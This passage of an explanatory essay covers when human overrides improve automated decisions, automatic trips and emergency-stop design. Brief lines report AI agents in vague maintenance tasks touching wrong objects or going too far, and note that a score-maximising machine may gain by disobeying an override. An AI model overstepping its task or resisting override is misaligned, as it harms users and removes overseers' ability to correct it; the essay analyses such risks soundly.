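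Yao also presents a theorem that safe settings of a neural network have *measure zero*, meaning that a randomly chosen network has zero probability of being safe. The proof shows that small changes to a safe network can reduce its margin of safety. But a network with some margin to spare stays safe if the change is small enough, so safe settings can fill a region of nonzero volume. Yao claims that the result also holds when some error is allowed, but this is hard to reconcile with the paper's experiment, in which 186 of 50,000 randomly chosen simple policies (0.372%) met the 1% safety threshold.

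In arguing that safe systems are scarce, Yao assumes that only one behaviour is safe. Four yes-or-no features make 16 situations and 65,536 possible rules for when to act, so on that assumption one rule in 65,536 is safe. If the specification only forbids an action in one of the 16 situations, half of the rules are safe. Even if safe rules are rare, developers do not pick systems at random. Programmers routinely write working sorting programs, although almost no random string of characters is one.

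Yao defends the focus on worst cases by arguing that a capable system with a bad objective will seek out the situations its designers missed. This is a serious concern with any machine that maximises a proxy. But the theorem on verification addresses a different problem, that of systems someone has deliberately made hard to check.

### Sorting, signalling and open-ended tasks

How precisely people can specify a task therefore depends on the task. They can specify exactly what it means to sort a list of whole numbers. The output must contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times, and no number may come before a smaller one. These conditions cover every possible list, and anyone can check them by looking only at the input and output. This example refutes the claim that no algorithm perfectly encodes a human instruction. Small changes to the task bring back some vagueness,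 since anyone sorting surnames has to decide where "de la Cruz" belongs.

A railway signalling *interlock* stops signallers from setting conflicting routes. Engineers can specify exactly what it must do, under stated assumptions. A signal may show green only if the points along the route are locked in position, no conflicting route is set and the track ahead is clear. A station has a finite number of signals, points and track sections, so engineers can often prove that the interlock never breaks this rule. The rule prevents collisions only if the equipment detects every train and trains stop at red signals, and no proof about the interlock can guarantee either.

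Nobody has produced an exact specification for an open-ended task such as "run my shop while I'm away", or proved that none exists. In practice, it seems more likely that no specification could capture everything the owner wants, because the owner probably has no settled view on many of the choices that will come up.

Even then, parts of the task can have exact limits. The owner could have the bank's software stop the agent from spending more than £500 a day. This would cap the cost of a bad decision, though it would not help the agent decide what to stock.

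## When a human override improves the outcome

The bank's spending limit protects the shop owner without anyone watching the agent. For choices that nobody specified in advance, people usually want someone who can step in. Whether that person improves the outcome depends on how often they catch the machine's mistakes, how often they interrupt it when it is right, and how much harm each kind of error does.

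### Caught errors and false alarms

Let e be the chance that the machine is wrong on a given occasion, h the chance that the person overrides it when it is wrong, and f the chance of a false alarm when it is right. Let B be the harm that a justified override prevents and C the cost of a needless one. On average, giving someone the authority to override prevents e × h × B of harm per occasion and adds (1 − e) × f × C in costs, so it pays when

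e × h × B > (1 − e) × f × C.

Suppose a person catches nine errors in ten (h = 0.9) and raises a false alarm on one correct decision in a hundred (f = 0.01). The table shows the results when this person reviews 100,000 decisions, first by a reliable machine and then by a machine in conditions its specification did not cover.

| | Reliable machine (e = 0.001) | Unforeseen conditions (e = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
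| Wrong decisions | 100 | 10,000 |
| Wrong decisions overridden | 90 | 9,000 |
| False alarms | 999 | 900 |
| Share of overrides that are justified | 8% | 91% |
| Override authority pays if B exceeds | 11.1 × C | 0.1 × C |

The person is equally good in both columns, but with the reliable machine, false alarms outnumber caught errors eleven to one because there are few errors to catch and many correct decisions to interrupt. That ratio is not a reason to remove the override. If only 8% of the alarms pulled on French trains were justified, the alarms would still be worth having as long as each justified pull prevented more than eleven times the harm of a needless stop. An injury like the one at West Wickham is surely worse than eleven ten-minute delays.

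Rearranging the inequality separates the machine's reliability from the person's judgement:

B/C > ((1 − e)/e) × (f/h).

The ratio f/h is small when the person can tell wrong decisions from right ones. If f equals h, the person overrides equally often whether the machine is right or wrong, and the condition becomes e × B > (1 − e) × C. This is also the condition for never using the machine's decision. So if the person cannot tell when the machine is wrong, the machine's owner can do at least as well by deciding beforehand whether to use it.

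An average value of e can hide where the errors occur. Suppose 1% of the 100,000 decisions are made in unforeseen conditions, where the machine is wrong one time in ten, and the rest in ordinary conditions, where it is wrong one time in a thousand. About half of all the errors then come from that 1%. A person who steps in only in unforeseen conditions catches 90 errors and raises 9 false alarms. If the person can also step in under ordinary conditions, they catch another 89 errors but raise another 989 false alarms. A monitor that detects when an environment assumption has failed could therefore be useful even if it cannot identify the right action, because it can alert a person when attention is needed.

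The inequality also makes the lock on flight 2904's thrust reversers look more reasonable than the accident alone suggests. Reverse thrust in the air can be catastrophic. In 1991 a reverser deployed on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 climbing out of Bangkok, and all 223 people on board died. If B and C are about equal, the lock is wrong on one flight in 100,000, and pilots would catch nine in ten of these errors, an override helps only if they wrongly release the lock on fewer than about nine flights in a million. These rates are only illustrative. Airbus could make wrongful releases less likely by letting pilots release the lock only when another instrument, such as the radio altimeter, indicates that the aircraft is on the ground.

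B and C are averages too. An override may replace one wrong decision with another, which lowers B. The cost of employing and training the person also counts against the arrangement. The calculation assumes the machine will obey the override, but a machine that maximises a score may score higher by disobeying.

### The professor's broken leg

Nobody knows h and f in advance, but psychologists and economists have studied what happens when people are allowed to overrule a formula. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that gives a high probability that a professor will go to the cinema on a particular evening. Anyone who then learns that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. Broken legs are too rare to have affected the data behind it, and a person can recognise one almost without error, so h is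 high and f is close to zero.

Meehl did not think such cases were common. He reviewed about twenty comparisons between formulas and clinicians, and the formula did about as well or better in all but one. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who could depart freely from a formula found too many exceptions, so their wrong corrections outnumbered their right ones. These clinicians had overridden the formula on evidence much weaker than a broken leg.

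### Managers and judges who overrode a score

Hiring managers appear to make the same mistake. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that recruited for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could ignore the rating. Workers hired after a location adopted the test stayed about 25% longer. After adopting the test, the firms hired 91,000 people through 445 managers. The more often a manager chose a lower-rated applicant over an available higher-rated one, the sooner that manager's recruits tended to leave. When a manager's rate of such exceptions was one standard deviation higher, recruits stayed about 6% less time.

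The firms did not assign discretion to managers at random, so other explanations are possible. The data also do not record job offers, so a manager who seems to have preferred a yellow applicant may have hired one only after every green applicant declined. Hoffman and colleagues found the same pattern in groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where managers were less likely to have run out of greens. They also compared red applicants hired as exceptions with better-rated applicants from the same group who were passed over and hired in a later month. The greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds, and the yellows about 12% longer. In the six firms that recorded output per hour, exceptions brought no detectable improvement, so there was no sign that managers were accepting shorter stays in exchange for more productive workers.

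Bail judges are harder to assess because no one learns whether a detained defendant would have missed a court date or committed a crime if released. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) addresses this problem using data from a large American city where the courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. Lenient judges release many of the kinds of defendant whom strict judges detain, so their cases can be used to estimate how the detained defendants would have behaved. The paper compares each judge with the city's risk algorithm at the same release rate, so that judges don't count as less accurate simply because they prefer to release more people.

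On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct before trial by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ten per cent of judges did better than the algorithm, but 90% did worse, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They also had similar years of experience, so a court could not have identified them by seniority. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. The algorithm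 lacks information about that earlier case, but the information is almost useless for predicting what the next defendant will do.

A judge or manager may also override a score to account for something it leaves out. If researchers then measure success by the same proxy, a good override will look like a mistake. This objection is weaker for bail than for most decisions, because the law in that city allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. It would be stronger for sentencing, where judges may lawfully pursue several aims.

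### Workers who could see what the score missed

The strongest field evidence for human overrides comes from a software fault. In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave the staff of its child-welfare hotline a computer-generated risk score from 1 to 20 for each report of possible abuse or neglect. If the score for the risk of a child being removed from home was 18 or more, workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The county later discovered that the system had miscalculated some inputs, often by recording a zero where a family had a history. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this fault to find out whether workers noticed when a score was wrong. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the county introduced the tool.

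The workers did not know about the fault, but they partly corrected for it. They investigated 66% of all reports that the system marked for mandatory investigation, and 57% of those it had marked by mistake. They did better when the score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. More than half of the investigated families whose score was too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others. The social workers who made the decisions about services had visited the families at home, so those decisions are some evidence that the hotline workers had identified real need and had not just matched the correct score.

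Workers still followed 57% of the mistaken instructions to investigate. If their rates of departing from the score are used as estimates of h and f, then h is about 0.43 and f is at most about 0.34, so workers were only slightly able to recognise an overestimate. These values are rough because the county also expected workers to weigh other factors, so departing from a correct score was not necessarily an error.

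De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the corrections mainly to the workers' access to information, since they heard the call and could look up the family's correct records in the county's database. The workers had also learned the job before the score existed. The researchers could not test which of these mattered, or establish whether staff who had always worked with the score would have done as well.

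Two experiments in car-parts retailing had opposite overall results, but human knowledge helped in the same circumstances in both. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) tested a tool that recommended which products to remove from which stores. For each of 4,397 products, the retailer followed the tool in a random 15% of stores and the merchants' decisions elsewhere. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, but increased it for products whose sales were still growing, which presumably had less sales history to learn from.

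In the later experiment, merchants could change the demand forecast that went into an inventory algorithm, but the algorithm still made the final calculation. Letting merchants adjust the forecast raised profits by 4.92% compared with full automation (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025, *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*). The experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants. Human review cut the average squared error of the forecasts from 5.98 to 2.35 for growing products, but made almost no difference for established ones.

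The web appendix to that study also explains why useful knowledge may not be enough. Let ε be the error in the machine's forecast and η the change a merchant makes. The variance of the new error is

Var(ε + η) = Var(ε) + Var(η) + 2 Cov(ε, η).

The merchant's adjustments add Var(η) to the variance of the forecast error, and this is only noise unless the adjustments are related to the machine's error. Review reduces the variance only if Cov(ε, η) is below −½ Var(η), so the merchant has to raise forecasts that are too low and lower those that are too high, reliably enough to outweigh the noise. In the experiment, the merchants' changes added 2,361 to the variance, but the covariance term removed 4,130, a net reduction of about 1,770. A merchant with some knowledge can still make the forecasts worse by changing too many of them or changing them too much.

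Care and effort probably mattered too. Kesavan and colleagues report that about two-thirds of the net gain came from the 10% of products that had earned the most the year before. For some low-earning products, review reduced profits. The two experiments had opposite results, which might mean that people do better when they supply a missing fact than when they replace the final decision. But the two tasks also differed in other ways, and no experiment here isolated this difference.

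A wider comparison suggests that human adjustments usually improve forecasts only modestly. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies. Adjustments improved accuracy and bias for just over half of the products. Increases were more likely than decreases to make a forecast worse, and large decreases were especially likely to help. A company could therefore ask for a reason before it accepts an increase.

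### Combinations that did worse than the machine

People and AI together often do worse than the better of the two would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the combinations performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. This comparison is demanding because a combination can do better than the person alone and still do worse than the AI alone.

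Combining people with an AI tended to help when people outperformed the AI on their own, and to hurt when the AI did better. In an experiment on identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the combination 90%. In another, on detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people assisted by the AI 69%.

Extra information cannot fully explain those two results, because the people and the AI were judging the same reviews and photographs. The bird identifiers presumably knew enough to recognise many of the AI's mistakes, whereas people who could barely tell fake reviews from real ones had little basis for rejecting its answer. Either private information or greater skill can make h larger than f. As AI systems overtake people at more tasks, skill becomes a weaker reason for an override, and the case for one depends more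 on information the machine does not have.

Most of these experiments also tested ordinary cases, in which the AI worked roughly as its developers expected. They are little evidence of how well people would do in conditions nobody foresaw, where e may be a hundred times higher and a much less accurate person could still be worth having.

### When an override is necessary

A human override can improve the outcome and still be unnecessary, because a better specification or an automatic device might achieve the same improvement more reliably. The case for a human override is strongest when five conditions all hold, each corresponding to part of the inequality.

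| Condition | Effect | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| The circumstances are ones the specification did not foresee | Raises e | Most interventions interrupt correct work |
| The harm is severe or irreversible | Raises B compared with C | People can accept the error and correct it afterwards |
| The person knows something relevant that the machine does not | Raises h compared with f | The person overrides at random |
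| There is time to act | Keeps h above zero | The harm is complete before the person reacts |
| There is a better state to move to | Keeps B above zero | The override exchanges one harm for another |

An override most needs to be human when circumstances are unforeseen. If engineers can foresee a danger and describe it precisely, they can usually write it into the specification or build a device that reacts to it. They cannot do this for a danger nobody has thought of, but a person on the spot may still recognise it.

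Irreversibility matters because a needless stop often causes only a delay. A bank can send a wrongly blocked payment an hour later, but it may never recover one that went to a thief. When anyone can undo a mistake with one click, there is little reason to have a person check every action in advance.

These conditions favour a veto for many of the AI agents described earlier. In the deliberately vague maintenance tasks that Ji and colleagues set, agents touched the wrong object or went too far in more than half the runs in which they acted. If e is 0.6, even a mediocre reviewer who catches half the errors and wrongly blocks three correct actions in ten is worth having if B exceeds 0.4 times C. The person who wrote the instruction is the natural reviewer, because they know which old branch they meant. The agent can wait for their answer before deleting anything. For clear instructions about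 harmless actions, e and B are both much smaller, and asking for approval each time would mostly waste the user's time.

An override can fail even when all five conditions hold, as they did at West Wickham. The drivers there had the passenger on their monitors and enough time to keep the train at the platform, but neither saw her. People miss things because of inattention, workload and misplaced trust in the machine, so an organisation that relies on an override needs evidence of how often its own staff notice errors on the job.

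If one of the conditions fails, adding a person can do harm. The designer may accept a higher e, assuming the person will catch the errors, when that person lacks both the information and the time to do so. A more cautious machine with nobody nominally in charge of correcting it would be safer.

### What an automatic trip can do

If harm comes too fast for a person to react, an *automatic trip* can sometimes take over. It monitors a quantity and brings the system to its safe state when that quantity crosses a limit. A common household example is the residual-current device, which compares the current flowing out to an appliance with the current flowing back. If the two differ by about 30 thousandths of an ampere, some of the current may be passing through a person, and the device cuts the power within 0.3 seconds. The person receiving the shock may be unable to let go of the wire or reach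 a switch.

A trip has its own values of h and f, and the same inequality applies. Its designer has to know which quantity signals danger, but does not have to foresee every cause. The residual-current device reacts in the same way to a drill that hits a cable and a hairdryer that falls into a bath. Trips do not help with harms that no sensor measures. For example, no simple reading would reveal that an agent running a shop is slowly driving away its regular customers.

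British railways use a trip called the Train Protection and Warning System, which applies the brakes if a train passes a protected red signal or approaches one too fast. A device that detected a dragged object could work similarly. At Ealing Broadway, where the driver took about eight seconds to brake, a sensor in the door could have cut the power almost at once. It would also have stopped some trains because a coat hem was caught in the door, so its value of f matters as much as its speed.

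Engineers can reduce missed dangers and false alarms together by using several sensors. Many nuclear reactors shut down when at least two of three or four independent sensors cross a limit. Suppose each of three sensors misses 1% of real dangers and gives a false signal 1% of the time. The chance that two or more fail in the same way is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

so both rates fall from 1% to about 0.03%. The calculation holds only if the sensors fail independently. If all three rest on the same false assumption about the world, they will be wrong together, however many the designer adds. The voting rule matters too. The Warsaw lock released reverse thrust only when both shock absorbers had compressed, which made a wrong release in the air less likely but allowed a single uncompressed shock absorber to keep it locked on the ground.

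An aircraft can't safely shut down in flight, so an automatic safety system has to perform a manoeuvre instead. Since 2014, the US Air Force has fitted its F-16 fighters with a system that predicts when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, then rolls it level and pulls it up. The system waits until almost the last moment because acting earlier would often interrupt a pilot who was flying low on purpose. In 2016 it recovered an F-16 whose student pilot had passed out in a tight turn. A conscious pilot can override the system, which makes sense because the pilot may know something that isn't on its terrain map.

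Automatic trips can also act first and people afterwards. Nuclear designers in several countries follow a thirty-minute rule, which requires a plant's automatic systems to keep it safe for the first half hour after a fault without operator action. The operators can use that time to work out what has gone wrong and whether the designers had considered it.

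## How emergency stops work, and when stopping is dangerous

An emergency stop relies on a person to notice danger, so unlike an automatic trip, it can cover dangers that no sensor on the machine measures. The international standard *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015) sets out the principles for designing emergency stops. The person decides only whether to stop, because the designer has already decided how the machine will stop and what state it will be left in. If the designer chose wrongly, a stop that works as designed can still hurt somebody.

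### From the button to standstill

A factory conveyor can have a red, mushroom-shaped emergency stop button beside it. While the conveyor runs, a small current flows through the button's contacts to a control cabinet. This current keeps two large switches, called *contactors*, closed so that power can reach the motor. Pressing the button interrupts the current, so both contactors spring open and the motor loses power.

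The circuit is fail-safe, since a cut wire or a loose plug has the same effect as pressing the button. If the button had to send a current to stop the machine, a broken wire could go unnoticed for years, until somebody pressed the button and nothing happened. The drawback is that the machine stops needlessly whenever a connection works loose. Engineers accept this on most machines, but they often wire fire-extinguishing gas systems the other way round, because otherwise a loose wire could fill an occupied room with gas.

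Electrical contacts can weld together, and the weld may be stronger than the spring meant to pull them apart. The standard's first edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (1996), therefore requires "positive mechanical action". In an electrical button, this means *direct-opening* contacts, which rigid parts push apart using the force of the person's hand. Direct opening doesn't help if the contacts have come loose from the back of the button, because pressing it then no longer separates them and the current keeps flowing. Some manufacturers add an extra contact that opens if this happens.

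Contactors can weld too, so two are placed one after the other on the same supply, and either can cut the power alone. If each fails to open once in 10,000 presses, and they fail independently, both fail together once in 100 million. But if one welds and nobody notices, the chance of failure returns to one in 10,000. The *safety relay*, which connects the button to the contactors, therefore checks that both have opened before it allows a restart. This check catches a single weld, but not a short circuit that welds both contactors at once.

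A machine may keep moving after its power is cut. Many machines therefore have spring-loaded brakes that electricity holds off, so cutting the power also applies the brakes.

The button stays in after someone presses it, which engineers call *latching*. Without a latch, the machine could start again as soon as the person let go. ISO also rules out a button that can latch without sending the stop command, because people would see a pressed button and assume the machine was safe to touch. Releasing the button must not start the machine, only allow it to be restarted with a separate command, because the person releasing the button may not be able to see a colleague clearing a jam at the far end.

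A long conveyor may have a pull rope along its side instead of a row of buttons. Under the 1996 edition, the machine has to stop if the rope breaks. The reset should be somewhere with a view of the whole rope. If that isn't practicable, the instructions should tell people to inspect the machine along the rope's full length before resetting it.

### The main rules and the reasons for them

The 2015 edition requires the emergency stop to work at all times and to override every other function in every operating mode. This matters because a machine's less common modes are often its most dangerous. For example, a technician setting up a robot may have to run it with the safety gate open. If the stop worked only in normal production, it would not work while someone was within reach of the arm.

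An emergency stop must not disable other protection, such as a means of releasing trapped people. If a worker's hand is caught between two rollers, stopping them prevents further injury but doesn't free the hand. The rollers may have to move apart or reverse, which can take power. ISO also gives the example of a magnetic chuck, an electromagnet that holds a piece of metal while a machine grinds or cuts it. If the emergency stop switched off the magnet, the metal could fly across the workshop. So even on an ordinary workshop machine, the emergency stop shouldn't be specified as cutting all power.

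An emergency stop may supplement guards and other safeguards but not replace them, because it does nothing until someone notices the danger and presses the button. It also doesn't protect someone who climbs inside a machine to repair it, because anyone can release the button and restart the machine. Repair workers usually switch off the main power supply and lock the switch in the off position with their own padlocks.

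The most ambitious rule is that nobody should have to think about the consequences before pressing the button. People who had to work out what else would stop might hesitate, or leave the decision to someone more senior. The rule shifts that work from the person facing the danger to a designer working months or years earlier, who must foresee every situation in which someone might press the button. The designer's decision about what the button does is part of the specification, so it can be incomplete too.

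ISO does not require an emergency stop on machines where it would not reduce the risk, or on hand-held machines. Someone using an electric drill can usually stop it by releasing the trigger.

### A stopping distance

Suppose an automatic cart is moving at 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace, towards something its sensors can't detect. A person beside the button takes 1.0 second to notice and press it. The circuit takes another 0.1 seconds to apply the brakes, which then slow the cart by 1.5 metres per second every second. If v is the speed, t₁ the person's reaction time, t₂ the circuit's delay and a the deceleration, the cart travels

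d = v × t₁ + v × t₂ + v²/(2a) = 1.5 + 0.15 + 0.75 = 2.4 metres.

The cart covers 1.5 of those 2.4 metres before anyone has pressed the button. The table shows what different changes would achieve.

| Change | Before the press (m) | Circuit (m) | Braking (m) | Total (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 2.40 |
| Circuit twice as fast | 1.50 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 2.33 |
| Brakes twice as strong | 1.50 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 2.03 |
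| Cart at half the speed | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 1.01 |
| Cart at twice the speed | 3.00 | 0.30 | 3.00 | 6.30 |
| Button two metres away from the person | 3.38 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 4.28 |
| Sensor that reacts in 0.1 seconds instead of a person | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 1.05 |

Improving the electronics barely shortens the stopping distance. Doubling the cart's speed more than doubles that distance, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. If someone has to walk two metres to the button at 1.6 metres per second, the cart travels nearly two metres further.

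Stronger brakes help a little, but they can tip over the cart's load. Suppose the cart carries a box 40 centimetres wide whose centre of mass is a metre above its base. If the box doesn't slide, it tips over once the deceleration exceeds 9.81 × 0.2/1.0, or about 2 metres per second every second. Brakes twice as strong would exceed that and throw the box off the front of the cart. ISO therefore lists the choice of deceleration among the things that make a stop "appropriate".

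The calculation also shows why the button can't replace a guard. If someone were standing two metres ahead, the cart would still hit them at about 1.1 metres per second, even if the person at the button did everything right. The button is more useful for dangers further off, or for harm that is already happening and will get worse.

### Switches that a person has to hold

An emergency stop needs somebody to act. A machine with a *dead man's switch* runs only while a person holds down a handle or pedal, so it stops if they faint, fall or walk away. Walk-behind lawnmowers sold in the United States have had one since 1982, and the blades must stop within three seconds of the user letting go.

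A dead man's switch detects pressure, and its designer assumes that pressure means an alert operator. In January 2003, a driver had a heart attack at the controls of a train near Waterfall, south of Sydney. His body kept the pedal down, and the train left the track on a curve, killing him and six other people. To check that the driver is alert, many trains now also have a *vigilance device*, which sounds a buzzer every minute or so and applies the brakes unless the driver responds.

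A robot programmer working within reach of the arm usually holds a *three-position enabling switch*. The robot can move only while the programmer presses the switch halfway. Letting go stops the robot, and so does squeezing hard, because a frightened person may clench instead of letting go. With an ordinary two-position switch, clenching would keep the robot running. As the hand relaxes after a squeeze, the switch passes through its middle position again, so designers keep the robot off until the programmer has let go completely.

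Industrial robots generally move at no more than a quarter of a metre per second in this mode. By the cart's formula, with the same reaction time, delay and braking, the arm would travel about 30 centimetres before stopping. The low speed protects the programmer as much as the switch does.

### The current standard and the law from January 2027

The current edition of ISO 13850 is the third, from 2015. Genorma, an online catalogue of standards, records that ISO confirmed it in December 2020, and StandICT.eu lists it as published.

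On 20 January 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces the 2006 machinery directive, the law behind the standard. The new regulation also applies in Northern Ireland, according to a paper published by the Northern Ireland Assembly.

Most machines must have at least one emergency stop device that is easy to see and quick to reach, and that stops the dangerous process as fast as possible without creating further risks. It must work in every mode, stay engaged until someone releases it, and back up other safeguards without replacing them. Releasing it may only allow the machine to be restarted, not restart it. If machines work together, the device must also stop connected equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running. A power or network failure must not prevent a machine from stopping once someone has given the command.

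The regulation also requires something like an enabling switch for work with the guards open. The machine may then perform dangerous functions only while a person holds a control, and only in conditions that reduce the risk. If the designer cannot meet both of these conditions and two related ones, other measures must make the area safe.

Some of the regulation's rules cover machines that act with some autonomy and whose behaviour is meant to evolve, for example through learning. Their control systems must keep them within a "defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct the machines at all times to keep them safe. An engineer can measure the movement space, but the task is much harder to define, for the same reasons that open-ended tasks are hard to specify.

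An amendment that took effect in July 2026 moves the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery out of the EU's AI Act, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write them into the machinery rules. The Machinery Regulation still applies from January 2027.

Manufacturers have a practical reason to follow the ISO standard. According to an annex to the British edition, BSI's *Safety of machinery* (2015), once the EU had cited the standard under the 2006 directive, a machine built to the standard was presumed to meet that directive's requirement for emergency stops. The EU has to cite the standard again for the same presumption to apply under the new regulation. The regulation does not cover trains, aircraft or ordinary road vehicles, which have their own rules.

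### Stop categories

An electrical standard for machines, IEC 60204-1, distinguishes three kinds of stop by what happens to the power.

| Category | What happens | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power goes off at once | A simple conveyor with spring-applied brakes |
| 1 | The motors slow the machine under control, then the power goes off | A heavy robot arm, or a spindle that would otherwise keep turning for minutes |
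| 2 | The motors slow the machine under control, and the power stays on | A robot arm that pauses with a load in its grip |

A category 0 stop depends on the fewest parts, but it isn't always the quickest. If the cart had no brake and friction slowed it by 0.3 metres per second every second, it would roll for 3.75 metres after the power went off, five times as far as with braking. In a category 1 stop the motor can do the braking, but only if the motor and its electronics are working. A timer usually cuts the power after a set delay, whether or not the machine has stopped.

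The ISO standard has allowed only categories 0 and 1 for emergency stops since its 1996 edition. After a category 2 stop, only the control system keeps the machine still, so a single fault could set it moving while someone is leaning into it. The European regulation accepts category 2 stops for ordinary operation if the machine monitors that it is staying still.

These rules assume that a machine is safer without power. This is true of most workshop machines, but some processes are safe only while something keeps running.

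### Processes that need power to stay safe

Imagine a tank in which ten tonnes of liquid react and give off 500 kilowatts of heat, while cooling water removes the heat as fast as it appears. If someone cuts all the power, the cooling pump stops but the reaction continues. Suppose that warming a kilogram of the liquid by one degree takes two kilojoules. The temperature then starts to rise by

500/(10,000 × 2) = 0.025 degrees per second,

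or 1.5 degrees per minute. At that rate, the liquid would take 27 minutes to become 40 degrees hotter. But many reactions run about twice as fast for every ten degrees of warming, so each ten degrees takes half as long as the ten before. The whole rise then takes about nine minutes, if the ingredients don't run out first.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how people and institutions halt dangerous systems, calls the alternative a *sequenced shutdown*. In the imaginary tank, this might mean closing the supply of fresh chemicals, cooling and stirring until the reaction dies down, lowering the pressure, and then switching off. Plants have automatic trips that close or open valves in a set order. These are often fail-safe, but the designer has to work out the safe position for each valve. If power fails, the supply valve should usually close, while the cooling-water valve should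 open.

Deciding to stop such a plant takes knowledge, which conflicts with ISO's rule that nobody should have to consider the effects. Perez writes that American law assigns emergency shutdown to "qualified operators", though another worker may see the danger. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, the state changed its refinery rules. Any employee may now recommend a shutdown, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. This is a sensible compromise when a danger develops over minutes, but it would be a poor rule for a conveyor, which could injure someone before a worker got permission to stop it.

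Automatic shutdown systems run on software, which attackers can alter. Perez recounts that in 2017 investigators found a malicious program, later named Triton, in a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, designed to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state. Staff discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down, so the fail-safe design gave some protection against people trying to defeat it.

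A nuclear reactor also needs power for cooling after it stops. When the chain reaction ends, radioactive material in the fuel still produces around 6% of the reactor's full heat, and this declines slowly. At Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake, as designed. The tsunami then cut the power to the cooling systems, and the fuel in three reactors melted.

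Even a parked train may not be in a safe state. On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer left a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He had set too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also depended on the locomotives' own air brakes. These need air pressure to stay on, unlike the brakes that run the length of a train, which apply themselves when pressure falls. That night a fire broke out in the leading locomotive. According to Perez, the firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as the railway's instructions directed, and no other locomotive was running to supply air.

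The pressure leaked away, and just before one in the morning the train began to roll. It derailed in the middle of the town, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people. The firefighters had stopped the burning engine correctly, but the train depended on that engine to stay in its safe state. Canadian regulators responded with rules about how crews must secure a train before leaving it. Among other things, they banned leaving a locomotive coupled to loaded tank cars of dangerous goods unattended on a main line.

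### Passengers in a stopped train

Stopping a passenger train protects people from a collision but may trap them with another danger. At Holland Park station on the London Underground in 2013, an electrical fault in a motor filled a carriage with smoke. Passengers pulled the alarm. They couldn't open the doors and saw no sign that anyone was responding, so about thirteen of them, including children, climbed out from the ends of the carriages. Perez says they climbed onto the track, where there may be live rails and other trains.

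In May 2023, around 100 of an estimated 500 passengers got themselves out of a train at Clapham Common that had stopped with two of its six carriages in the tunnel. The alarm had worked, but according to Perez's summary of the findings, RAIB's investigators concluded that people became more frightened because nobody seemed to be answering it and no staff were in sight. The investigators considered the failure to apply the lessons of Holland Park a possible underlying cause.

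Doors normally stay shut when part of a train is outside the platform, so that nobody steps out into a tunnel. This works only if passengers wait, and passengers who smell smoke and are told nothing have good reason not to. An announcement within the first minute would have taken little effort and might have persuaded them to wait. So a specification for stopping a train safely has to include what the staff do next and who opens which doors.

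A stopped train is also an obstacle to the train behind. Perez quotes the Metropolitan Railway's rules of 1898, which required the guard of a train stopped on the line to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, fixing small explosive charges to the rail on the way. The charges went off under the wheels of any following train and warned its driver to stop. If the driver then saw no further signal, he had to treat its absence as a danger signal, which made the arrangement fail-safe.

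The walk takes about 13 minutes, but a train at 60 miles per hour covers the same distance in 45 seconds. The method therefore became less useful as trains got faster. Crews now warn the signaller by radio or telephone, or clip a wire across the rails so that the signalling system registers a train there and turns the signals behind it red.

Stopping can also hurt passengers directly. People standing on an escalator keep moving when the steps stop, so an emergency stop, which acts immediately, may throw them off balance. Engineers developed a more gradual "glide stop" for ordinary halts. On the Washington Metro's escalators, it brought the steps to rest within 60 inches (1.5 metres). But a gentle stop would be wrong if the steps had caught somebody's clothing, as happened in 2026 at Davis station, near Boston, to a man who later died. No single deceleration suits both situations, and pressing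 the button doesn't indicate which one has occurred.

### Robots that fall over

A robot that walks on two legs stays up by constantly adjusting its motors, much as a person does. Cutting the power makes it fall. Suppose the robot is 1.7 metres tall, falls like a rigid pole and is leaning by two degrees when the power goes off. It would lean by 60 degrees after about a second and a half, and its head would hit the floor at

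√(3 × 9.81 × 1.7) ≈ 7 metres per second,

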